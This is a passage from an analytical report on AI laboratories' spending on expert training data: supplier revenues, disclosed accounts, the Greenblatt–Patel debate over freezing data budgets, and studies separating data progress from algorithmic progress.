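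Dzieza and Field report that no good statistics exist on how much AI laboratories spend on data, but that investors and industry insiders roughly estimated the total at over $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies.

The $10 billion estimate is hard to reconcile with the suppliers' revenues. Scale's expected $2 billion, Mercor's $361 million, Turing's $300 million, and the late-2025 annualised revenues of Handshake and micro1 ($150 million and $100 million) come to about $2.9 billion. Surge and all the smaller sellers would have had to earn the other $7 billion, almost six times what Surge earned in 2024. The estimate is probably too high unless it includes things these companies don't sell, such as licensed text or work done inside the laboratories.

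Market research firms underestimate the data-labelling market. Contrary Research's profile of Surge cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for the whole market in 2026, but Mercor alone was selling at a rate of $2 billion a year by that June. Contrary Research suspects that these reports miss the large private contracts between suppliers and laboratories.

It also gives a much larger estimate of $35 billion to $70 billion. This takes half of the roughly $700 billion of capital spending by the largest US cloud companies in 2026 and assumes that companies spend 10% to 20% as much on data as on compute. The 10% to 20% figure comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data. Taking half is also poorly justified, because half is compute's share of AI companies' expenses. There is little reason to apply that share to cloud companies' capital spending, much of which pays for data centres that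 serve customers.

A firmer lower figure for 2026 is about $5.6 billion a year. This is the sum of the latest annualised revenues of Mercor, Handshake and micro1, which total about $3.5 billion, and the 2024 revenues of Surge and Scale. It includes some double counting and some revenue from customers other than AI laboratories. It would be too low if Surge and Scale have grown since 2024, as Scale says it has.

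### What the laboratories disclose

Figures for individual laboratories are scarce. According to Contrary Research, Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year. The six leading Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in one year, but no published figure confirms that the company did so.

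Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, is a better kind of source because US rules require such filings to include audited annual accounts, although half-year figures are usually unaudited. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the filing's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion and its operating loss as $8.06 billion, so operating costs were about $12.65 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Purchases of expert data would presumably fall under research and development, along with far larger sums for compute.

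Epoch AI has compiled accounts for Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the prospectuses for their share sales in Hong Kong, where a listing requires an independent accountant's report. Anthropic's come from press reports that predate its filing.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
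|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included with staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Epoch AI's total for Anthropic is almost $3 billion below the total the filing implies. This may be partly because Epoch AI used a projected loss that excluded depreciation.

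None of these accounts has a line for data. If MiniMax and Z.ai recorded their data purchases under other costs, those purchases were at most 27% of MiniMax's total and 15% of Z.ai's. The true shares would be well below those limits, because the same line also covers costs such as marketing and rent.

### Data against the compute for final training runs

Zhu and Kang estimate that in 2024 the AI industry spent about 3.1 times as much on data labelling as on the compute used to train its leading models. They estimated data spending from the combined revenue of the major labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. For compute, they added up the publicly reported costs of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B, Grok 2, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.

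The compute figure explicitly covers only the marginal compute for the final training runs, excluding the cost of building data centres and all earlier research. But the data figure covers everything the suppliers sold, including data for abandoned models and work for customers that train no large models. Comparing the two therefore sets a whole industry's data purchases against only part of its training compute.

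In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. They estimate that final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, which both disclosed their research compute spending when they went public.

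Denain and Wu calculated the cost of a final run by dividing the number of operations in training by the number a chip can usefully perform in an hour, then multiplying by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched each company's spending to models released a quarter later, since a company pays for the compute before it releases the model. The margins of error are wide. The share of MiniMax's research compute spent on final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded, although Denain and Wu treat the lower number as a minimum because they could not also exclude Hailuo's research costs. Even by the highest of the three central estimates, more than three quarters of research compute went to work other than final runs.

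Both analyses include MiniMax, so an estimate of its data costs can be compared with several kinds of spending. Zhu and Kang note that the company spent about $500,000 on compute to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning on around 140,000 samples. If people had produced every sample at $100 each, the data would have cost $14 million.

| What the $14 million is compared with | Cost | Data as a proportion of it |
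|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning compute for M1 | $0.5 million | 28 times |
| Final runs for all MiniMax models released in 2025 | About $32 million | 44% |
| Research compute, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | 10% |
| Research compute and all staff, first nine months of 2025 | $190 million | 7% |

The $14 million is hypothetical because it depends on an assumed price per sample. Zhu and Kang point out that a company can also obtain samples by distillation, or training on another model's outputs. At $10 a sample, the data would still cost almost three times as much as the compute for M1's reinforcement learning, but only about 1% as much as the company's research compute. The table also compares one model's data with several models' compute, so MiniMax's total data costs may have been larger.

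Data spending could be higher relative to research compute at a frontier laboratory. If OpenAI had spent 3.1 times the cost of its final runs on data in 2024, the total would have been about $1.55 billion, or 31% of its spending on research compute. But that would have been three quarters of Surge and Scale's combined revenue from all customers that year. If OpenAI had accounted for a fifth of that revenue, its purchases would have equalled about 8% of its spending on research compute.

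Zhu and Kang's denominator suits a company that already knows how to build a model and only wants to train it. A frontier laboratory first has to find out what works, so it also pays for experiments, failed runs and researchers. The cost share of expert data (which equals the output elasticity under the conditions set out earlier) can measure how much the data contributes to research only if the denominator includes all of these costs.

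People in the data industry told Dzieza and Field that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run, and that spending ten hours or more on one rubric isn't unusual. At Mercor's estimated price of $115 an hour, 100,000 rubrics taking ten hours each would cost $115 million. These are sellers' accounts, and ten hours may not be the average. But if they are roughly right, human data is a large part of the cost of producing a particular model even when it is a small part of the research budget.

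### Expert data that has no invoice

Suppliers' revenues don't include the work that laboratories do themselves. Cohere, an AI company and early customer of Surge, moved its data annotation in-house in 2023, so it stopped paying Surge but still paid people to annotate data. The cost of engineers and researchers who write tasks, check purchased ones and repair faulty graders appears under salaries. Epoch AI attributes $2.9 billion of Anthropic's 2025 spending to staff and other costs. If a tenth of that went to such work, it would amount to $290 million, but no published figure gives the actual share.

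Laboratories also use compute to produce data, and Transformer reports guesses that this takes around 20% of their compute. Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A fifth of that would be about $1.2 billion, nearly twice what Mercor received from all its customers in the same six months. Some of this spending pays for models to write or check material that an expert might otherwise have written or checked, so it should not simply be added to spending on human expertise.

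The records that researchers leave when they work with their own company's models have no separate price. The $5.93 billion estimate for Anthropic includes internal use of Claude, and payroll covers the researchers' time.

Dzieza and Field report that the company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, has said its users produce exactly the kind of training data that laboratories pay for. Distillation can also give one laboratory the benefit of expert work that another has bought. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax's spending on data suppliers would not reflect the expertise behind Claude's answers.

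Human expertise would account for a larger share of research costs if the total spent on it included staff time, work records and distilled answers. Including the compute used to generate data would raise the share spent on data overall, but not necessarily the share spent on human data.

### Whether the share is rising

Total spending on expert data is almost certainly rising, but published records do not show whether it is rising faster than laboratories' other spending.

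Zhu and Kang, who make the only direct comparison over time, estimate that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while compute for final runs grew 1.3-fold. The whole market can't have grown that much. Surge and Scale together took in about $2.07 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would mean they took in only about $24 million in 2023, when Surge was already supplying both OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate looks more like an average of the suppliers' separate growth rates, which Mercor would dominate because it grew from almost nothing. Zhu and Kang say that the figure is largely due to Mercor and that they don't expect such growth to continue.

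Since then, the closest comparison is between one supplier, Mercor, and one laboratory, Anthropic. Mercor's annualised revenue rose fourfold in nine months, from $500 million in September 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Mercor therefore grew at a somewhat faster rate, but part of its growth was business taken from other suppliers. Several laboratories left Scale after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and OpenAI stopped buying from Surge that year but continued to buy from Mercor. Without recent figures from Surge and Scale, it is impossible to tell how much of Mercor's growth was new spending.

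The industry totals don't show how spending has changed over time, because they come from different methods. Surge's and Scale's combined revenues give about $2 billion for 2024, the insiders' estimate is over $10 billion for 2025, and the sum of supplier revenues is about $5.6 billion a year for mid-2026. If these figures were comparable, spending would have risen fivefold and then fallen by almost half, but no supplier or laboratory has reported anything like that fall.

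## Would progress slow much if spending on expert data were frozen?

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each AI company could spend only about $100 million a year on having human experts make or label individual examples. A company otherwise five years away from automating AI research would then need less than six years and eight months.

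Greenblatt wrote this to clarify what he had argued in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, came to the interview believing that expert data underlies most of today's AI progress. Neither man has measured the data's effect, so the estimate depends entirely on the reasons given for it.

### What a freeze would leave in place

A freeze is much milder than a ban. At Mercor's estimated price of $115 an hour, $100 million a year buys about 870,000 hours of expert work, or roughly 435 people working full time. The company would also keep the data it already owned.

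An AI company under such a freeze could still spend as much as it liked on research about data, which Greenblatt separates from buying data points. His example is the move from OpenWebText, an early collection of web pages for training language models, to FineWeb, a later and better-filtered one. Designing such a filter requires almost no understanding of the individual documents, and researchers can test it by training models on the filtered data. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt has also pointed out that automated researchers could run such tests themselves.

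Research is harder to separate from buying data in reinforcement learning. Working out what makes a debugging task useful for training is research, while paying an engineer to write 500 such tasks is buying data, but the same employee may do both. Greenblatt doesn't say how he would count that employee's salary. If it fell under the $100 million limit, the freeze would most hurt laboratories that build their own environments.

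In the interview he made a looser claim, that removing the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't make a huge difference. For a company spending $1 billion a year on this data, undoing two doublings would reduce spending to $250 million, a much smaller cut than the one in the written estimate.

### Greenblatt's reasons

His main reason is that companies spend far more on researchers and experiment compute than on data. He guessed on the podcast that they spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Data would then be 5% to 9% of the two combined, and a smaller share once salaries are included. He also says that spending on data isn't growing that fast. That is hard to reconcile with Mercor's rapid growth, though spending on compute has grown quickly too.

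A freeze could leave a company without most of its new data. For a loss that large, Greenblatt's other reasons matter more than the cost share, because they concern what could replace the data.

AI labour is one replacement for expert labour. Greenblatt thinks RL environments are much better than in 2024 mainly because companies have learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because models now do a lot of the building. He expects AI to speed up data production more than it speeds up other research, since even fairly weak models can help.

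He also thinks that most human labelling requires decent general judgement rather than more expertise than the model has. For example, a person may not need to know how to solve a task to check whether its instructions contradict its grader. If that is typical, a model could take over much of the labelling before it matched the best specialists.

Finally, he thinks training in one field improves performance in others. As far as he can tell, Anthropic isn't hiring many mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models keep getting better at mathematics and cybersecurity.

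On the podcast, Greenblatt proposed a thought experiment that would test these claims together. In it, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 builds two pipelines for the later stages of training, both with access to internet data. The first uses the best current methods and very little help from experts, and the second uses the methods of 2024 and a huge number of experts. Greenblatt expects the first to do quite well, but he admits that Mythos 5 might not be able to produce a model better than itself. Mythos 5 has also presumably learned from years of expert data already, so the experiment would show what happens if purchases nearly stop now, not whether Anthropic could have reached this point without them.

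### Patel's case for vast numbers of examples

Patel sets out the opposing view in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks companies have improved their models mostly by giving them more, better and more varied data.

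Patel argues that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for experts, because a model can't learn from its own attempts at a task unless some of them succeed. Companies therefore have to show it expert solutions first, in every field where they want it to be competent. To show how narrow these fields are, he points to Mercor's and Surge's job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research templates. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

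The advertisements are good evidence that laboratories find such narrow data worth buying, but weaker evidence that models need it to learn the skill. A model might have learned the skill some other way, perhaps a little later or a little less well.

Patel also argues that companies can't make up for scarce data by building bigger models. The usual scaling law gives a model's prediction error, or loss, as

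L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no amount of either removes, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. Because the terms for size and data are separate, making N infinite removes only the middle one. For a model that started with the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, the data needed to reach the same loss then falls by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the values in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, the factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Humans are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models, by his estimate, so size alone can't close the gap.

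This argument is sound for pretraining with today's algorithms. It applies less to expert data, which companies use mainly after pretraining, and it doesn't rule out a better learning algorithm that would need less data. Greenblatt thinks AI researchers would look for such an algorithm.

Patel's last piece of evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. He reasons that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy training tricks that way, so data must be driving most of the progress. But a strong model's answers reflect everything that made it strong, including its training methods and the computing power used for reinforcement learning. A competitor that trains on those answers gets some of the benefit of each, so its success doesn't show that the important part came from human experts.

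### What the price of Mechanize shows

In the interview, Patel cited a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments. He said labs evidently think good expert data is worth a lot. Greenblatt replied that, judging by spending, compute and staff must matter much more. Patel agreed that the money goes overwhelmingly to compute, but he compared data to oil, saying that oil is 1.5% of GDP and the economy would stop immediately without it.

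But a freeze on data spending would be more like limiting the economy to the amount of oil it bought some years ago than like taking away all its oil. The price of Mechanize is also weak evidence, because Google would presumably get the company's engineers and methods along with its environments, and Greenblatt's freeze would still allow Google to pay for the engineers and methods.

Patel also made the point, which deserved more attention, that compute is easier to scale up than data. Suppose a company has to raise the rate for all its experts to hire more of them. An extra hour of expert work then costs it more than the hourly rate, so it stops buying while an extra hour is still worth more than that rate, and data's share of spending understates its output elasticity. If buying 10% more data raises the price by 10%, the last hour costs the company twice the hourly rate, and a 5% share of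 spending should count as nearly 10%.

### Depue's forecast of equal budgets

Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, expects data to take a much larger share of spending. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, which agrees with him in *The Salience of Data*, describes him as an engineer who recently left OpenAI. Depue estimates current spending with data suppliers at about $7 billion a year and predicts more than $100 billion by 2030, so spending would have to nearly double every year. He says in one place that laboratories should invest equally in data and compute, but in another he says only that data spending will probably be a significant fraction of compute spending.

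Depue's argument begins with the scaling laws, under which companies have improved models by increasing model size and training data together. The internet supplied the data almost for free, but it contains only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, and Depue thinks hard tasks for reinforcement learning are running out too. Companies will have to license private data or pay experts to make more.

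He also expects the value of an extra dataset to rise as models improve. A model that can do 99% of a job still needs a person to do the last 1%, so data that teaches it that last 1% may be worth more than all the data that took it from 50% to 60%. Economists call this O-ring logic, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If Depue is right, expert data and the other inputs are strong complements.

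However, data and compute could be equally important without laboratories spending equally on them. A bicycle needs both a frame and wheels, but how much a manufacturer spends on each depends on its price. Spending on data would catch up with spending on compute only if laboratories had to pay more and more for data relative to compute and still couldn't replace it. That would be strong evidence against Greenblatt's view, but so far it is a forecast.

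Depue's total also includes much that Greenblatt's freeze would not affect, such as scanned books and licensed company records, and Depue focuses mainly on automating the whole economy. One reader replied that companies with valuable private data will refuse to share it, and that laboratories should instead build models that learn on the job, inside the customer's systems. Another reader suggested simulating physical and biological systems to generate new data, but warned that this fails in fields nobody yet understands well enough to simulate, such as cell biology.

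Depue and Greenblatt disagree about how laboratories have made progress in mathematics and cybersecurity. Depue thinks OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity come from dedicated research teams that collect high-quality data and build custom training tasks. Greenblatt sees Anthropic's progress in both fields as a sign that a laboratory can do well without many specialist labellers. Both could be right if those teams rely on models to make most of the tasks. Neither says how many experts the laboratories used.

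Even if data explains why one laboratory leads in mathematics, it may not explain why all of them improve. MBI Deep Dives concludes that if all laboratories had similar compute and talent, a lasting advantage would probably come from data. That assumption rules out compute and talent as causes of the differences between laboratories, but they could still cause most of the progress the laboratories share.

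### What the 25% figure requires

The table uses the constant-elasticity formula that relates the loss of an input to its cost share to show when Greenblatt's estimate would hold. It gives the elasticity of substitution at which progress would be exactly 25% slower, and Greenblatt is right if the true elasticity is higher. The calculation assumes that a company would otherwise spend $1 billion a year on expert data, so the freeze is a tenfold cut. It also assumes that the company buys its inputs sensibly, that its other inputs stay the same, and that output in the formula stands for the pace of AI progress. The last column is for a company that would otherwise spend $10 billion.

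| Data's share of research spending | Break-even elasticity, tenfold cut | Break-even elasticity, hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 4.0 |

If expert data has a 5% share, Greenblatt can be right about a tenfold cut even if the data is a fairly strong complement to everything else. With a 20% share, Greenblatt can be right only if the company can replace the data easily. Above about 28%, a tenfold cut would slow progress by more than 25% even if the other inputs were perfect substitutes. So if Depue is right that data and compute budgets will be equal, a freeze that looks tolerable today could become very damaging by 2030.

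The calculation leaves out two things that support Greenblatt's position. The company could keep using its old data, which would soften the effect of the cut at first. It could also spend the money it saved on chips and staff. With a 20% share, the savings would buy 22.5% more of everything else, and the break-even elasticity would fall from 2.1 to about 1.0. With a 5% share, redirecting the savings would make little difference because they would be so small.

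His estimate is easier to believe for the next two years than for the next ten, because a limit of $100 million a year becomes a deeper cut each year that spending would otherwise have grown. The last column shows how much harder the condition is to meet as the cut deepens.

Greenblatt and Patel agree that data is a small part of spending, so they disagree mainly about the elasticity, which nobody has estimated for expert data. The share is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list the shares of research spending that go to data and other inputs among the biggest unknowns that laboratories could resolve. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of these researchers name data as one of several possible bottlenecks and say that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of them.

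### How far a skill transfers

The elasticity for expert data depends heavily on transfer, or generalisation between tasks. If transfer is strong, a company that can't afford tasks from tax accountants can train on cheap tasks from elsewhere and lose little. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the strength of transfer was the crux, and that it was an empirical question.

Greenblatt's evidence is that models improved a great deal between GPT-4 and Mythos, even in fields where success is hard to check, such as essay writing. He would also bet that a random sample of the environments used to train Mythos would look very different from the work people give it. But laboratories were buying expert answers in law, medicine and many other fields during the same years, so the improvement could have come from transfer or from the purchased answers. Forethought judges that generalisation from reinforcement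 learning has been fairly limited so far, which is less favourable to Greenblatt's view.

Patel replied that even very clever people aren't much use in fields they don't know. A bright new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran, for example, wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt answered that a quick learner with some time to practise and talk to people would do a pretty good job, and that models are getting better at this kind of learning. He estimated that a current model can understand a large code base in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, while models from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached perhaps the understanding a person has after a day. Today's models still don't match someone who has worked on the code for two years.

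If that trend continues, a model could replace some expert training data with what it learns while working. The code base is a favourable example, though, because the model has access to everything it needs to read. Much of what an experienced negotiator knows isn't written down.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one skill. A critic of Patel's position points out that today's models do many things nobody had an exact example of, so they must have built those abilities from examples of simpler things. Laboratories already have plenty of data for programming if it is one skill, but they may have very little for repairing a training run on 10,000 chips if that is a separate skill from repairing a website.

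### AI research and every other job

Most of Patel's hard cases come from outside AI research. He asks how a model would learn to run a chip factory or persuade Congress to pass a bill without data from people who have done it. Greenblatt treats these as a later stage. He expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats people at every job around 2033. A shortage of data from politicians could delay the second milestone without delaying the first.

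A frozen budget would also cover much more of a single field than of the whole economy. Suppose a skill takes 300 experts working 40 hours each, which fits Patel's "hundreds". At $115 an hour, that costs about $1.4 million, so $100 million would pay for about 72 skills a year. That might be enough for most of the skills in AI research but would cover only a small part of the economy. If each expert had to work 400 hours, the same budget would pay for only about seven skills, which might not be enough even for AI research.

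Much of AI research also needs few outside experts, because a program can score the work. Greenblatt suggests that a company could put a subtle bug into a training program, ask the model to find it, and check the answer against the known bug. It could also turn the model's real research into training data. If an experiment produces a better training method, the company can reward the steps that led to it or build a new task from it.

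Patel accepts some of this. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he leaves open whether AI systems that learn less efficiently than people could still solve the remaining problems in AI research. After the interview, he wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that automated research could greatly speed up progress. Forethought expects that speed-up but thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research that would produce it.

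Greenblatt thinks the hardest part to learn from automatic scoring will be deciding which very large experiments to run, since a company gets only a few tries at them. Patel thinks that diagnosing problems in a large training run depends on the taste of extremely few people. If they are right, freezing spending on expert data would make little difference to these tasks, because too few people have done them for a company to hire hundreds, whatever its budget.

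## How much past progress came from better data

Better data probably explains a large part of the improvement in pretraining since 2019. But most of the measured gain came from choosing public text more carefully, and nobody has published a measurement of how much progress came from data that laboratories paid experts to make. Past progress therefore gives Greenblatt and Patel less evidence for their arguments than one might expect from the headline numbers.

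### The progress that compute does not explain

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, matching the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took about 700 times less training time in 2026 than in 2019, or roughly 2.5 times less each year.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress don't separate better data from other causes. Researchers compare models from different years, estimate how much of the improvement more compute would have produced, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Suppose training compute quadruples in a year, and models improve as much as they would have from a twelvefold increase in compute alone. The remaining factor of three includes every other change, whether to the architecture, the training settings or the training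 text.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of this kind. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and scored them by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. They began with the scaling law Patel uses, in which loss depends on the number of weights N and training tokens D, and replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

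N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which the field gets more out of each weight and each token. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even when actual compute stays the same. At the fitted rates, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute that developers actually used grew about a millionfold.

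Better data enters this calculation through b. If a language model learns twice as much per token from a new corpus, D_eff doubles, just as it would if a new algorithm let the model learn twice as much from the old corpus. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't separate the two effects.

Cunningham and colleagues break down the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3. They attribute 16.8% of it to more efficient use of data, only 2.1% to more efficient use of weights, and the rest to larger models and datasets. They mention the importance of data efficiency as a reason to think that data won't become a bottleneck, since models seem to need less of it each year. But if the corpora got better and the algorithms didn't, the same percentages would instead show how much models depend on good data.

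Even that split is uncertain. Anson Ho, one of the 2024 study's two lead authors, warns in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes move most of the gain from data to weights. The overall rate is uncertain too. Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. If those with the most compute also had the best algorithms and data, the fit could easily attribute the effect of compute to algorithms and data, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower for this reason. Ho calls this objection potentially devastating.

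### Millidge's argument

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He bases this on his experience in the field and admits that he offers no detailed evidence.

Beren's best example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). He describes their architectures and training set-ups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from barely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of model-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what people test models on. He also cites Microsoft's Phi series as a sign of how much models have improved at a fixed size and amount of compute. He can think of few purely algorithmic changes with a comparable effect.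 The largest on his list is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which itself depends on good tasks.

The Qwen3 comparison reflects the quantity of data as well as its quality, because Qwen3's dataset was much larger. Training on more tokens takes more compute, so that part of the difference isn't algorithmic progress under any definition. The measured size of "data progress" also depends on how closely the training data resembles the test. Beren compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth. He suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on a test of obscure forum posts from 2008, though he doesn't think anyone should care about such a test.

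He also cites the roughly $1 billion a year that he says Surge and Scale each receive, and the doctors and scientists whom labs pay to write questions with worked answers. This spending is his only evidence about expert data, and it shows how much labs wanted the data but not how much their models improved. It is also mostly for the stages after pretraining, which the 22,000-fold estimate leaves out.

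Ho finds the general argument plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, and he doubts that changes in architecture can explain that. He also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain. But he isn't sure that the argument fits the numbers. As Epoch AI points out, some of the studies that found very fast progress tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs, where the largest savings from data should appear.

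### How much architecture can account for

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the effect of individual changes. They trained small models, changing one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) or the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it 7.9-fold relative to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design for language before 2017. This was less than the 21.7-fold reduction expected from multiplying the separate savings.

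That is far below 22,000, but one of the efficiency gains grew with scale. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was about 8 times more efficient than the LSTM it replaced at the easier of two loss targets and 29 times more efficient at the harder one, which took more compute to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain. Balancing model size and data as the Chinchilla study advised multiplies this by 3.7, and the changes that help equally at every scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

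The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, but they name data selection as one possible source of this gap, along with better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in their extrapolation, and many small innovations they didn't test. If data explains the whole gap, it accounts for 19% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, the usual choice for gains that multiply. If data contributed a factor of three, the most they think likely based on other studies, it accounts for 11%.

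These percentages look low beside Beren's claim, but they are uncertain. They rely on extending a trend to 2023 models, which used about a hundred thousand times more compute than the largest LSTM runs. When Epoch AI extrapolated an earlier version of the same results to a compute budget about eight times larger, the total came to more than 20,000, which would leave almost nothing to attribute to data.

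Both studies also measure models by loss, which may miss much of what better data does. A corpus full of worked mathematics could make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting a Wikipedia article. Beren's claim is about useful abilities, so it isn't refuted by finding that better data accounts for a small share of the improvement in loss.

Part of the measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than from new data or new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a modern Transformer relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year just because training runs get larger. This modern Transformer uses only some groups of its weights for each token. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer is a constant twofold, so the same series of models shows no growth in relative efficiency when the ordinary Transformer is the baseline.

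### Old recipes on new data

Beren proposed a direct test of training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and again on 2025 data, with the same amount of compute. Ho and Whitfill asked for similar work in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They pointed out that experimenters can control which algorithm and corpus are used, unlike people who study published models.

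In September 2026, Patel and a co-author, Han, published such an experiment on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast. They chose one open model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models from scratch using combinations of these recipes and corpora, with compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

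Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions, and worked out how much less compute the newer versions needed to reach the same score.

| Change from the 2019 recipe and corpus | Compute saving by 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2025 model recipe only | 3.7 times |
| 2025 corpus only | 12.0 times |
| Both | About 15 times |

The last figure compounds the 1.57-fold yearly gain that they report for changing both. It is much smaller than 44, the product of 3.7 and 12, so the two gains seem to overlap. Patel and Han conclude that the gains are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. But a fit that is good on average can still be wrong for the combination that matters most, the newest recipe with the newest corpus.

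Data's share depends on which change is counted first. If all three savings start from the same 2019 baseline, new data gives a 12-fold saving when it comes first but only about a 4-fold saving when the new recipe is already in place. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 52% to 92% of the combined gain, so it contributed at least as much as the recipes in either order.

This result can be reconciled with Gundlach and colleagues' findings because Patel and Han start in 2019, after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM, so their comparison excludes the largest architectural gain. Both studies show small gains from later changes, 3.7 times in one and 2.6 times in the other. The Transformer could therefore be the biggest single cause of progress since 2012, even if data was the bigger cause after 2019.

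Larger training runs also provide some evidence that filtering data can yield large gains. Gundlach and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison of pretraining datasets at budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, up to a thousand times the scale of Patel and Han's biggest runs. The researchers who ran the comparison claimed a tenfold saving in compute for DCLM, their new filtered dataset, while most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

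However, the advantage of better data may be smaller for frontier models. Patel and Han's largest compute budget was about a millionth of what leading models used in 2024. Bad text does a lot of harm to small models because they have little capacity, but it may not harm large ones. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, and a laboratory that has to train on the same text dozens of times may do worse than one with a larger, messier corpus.

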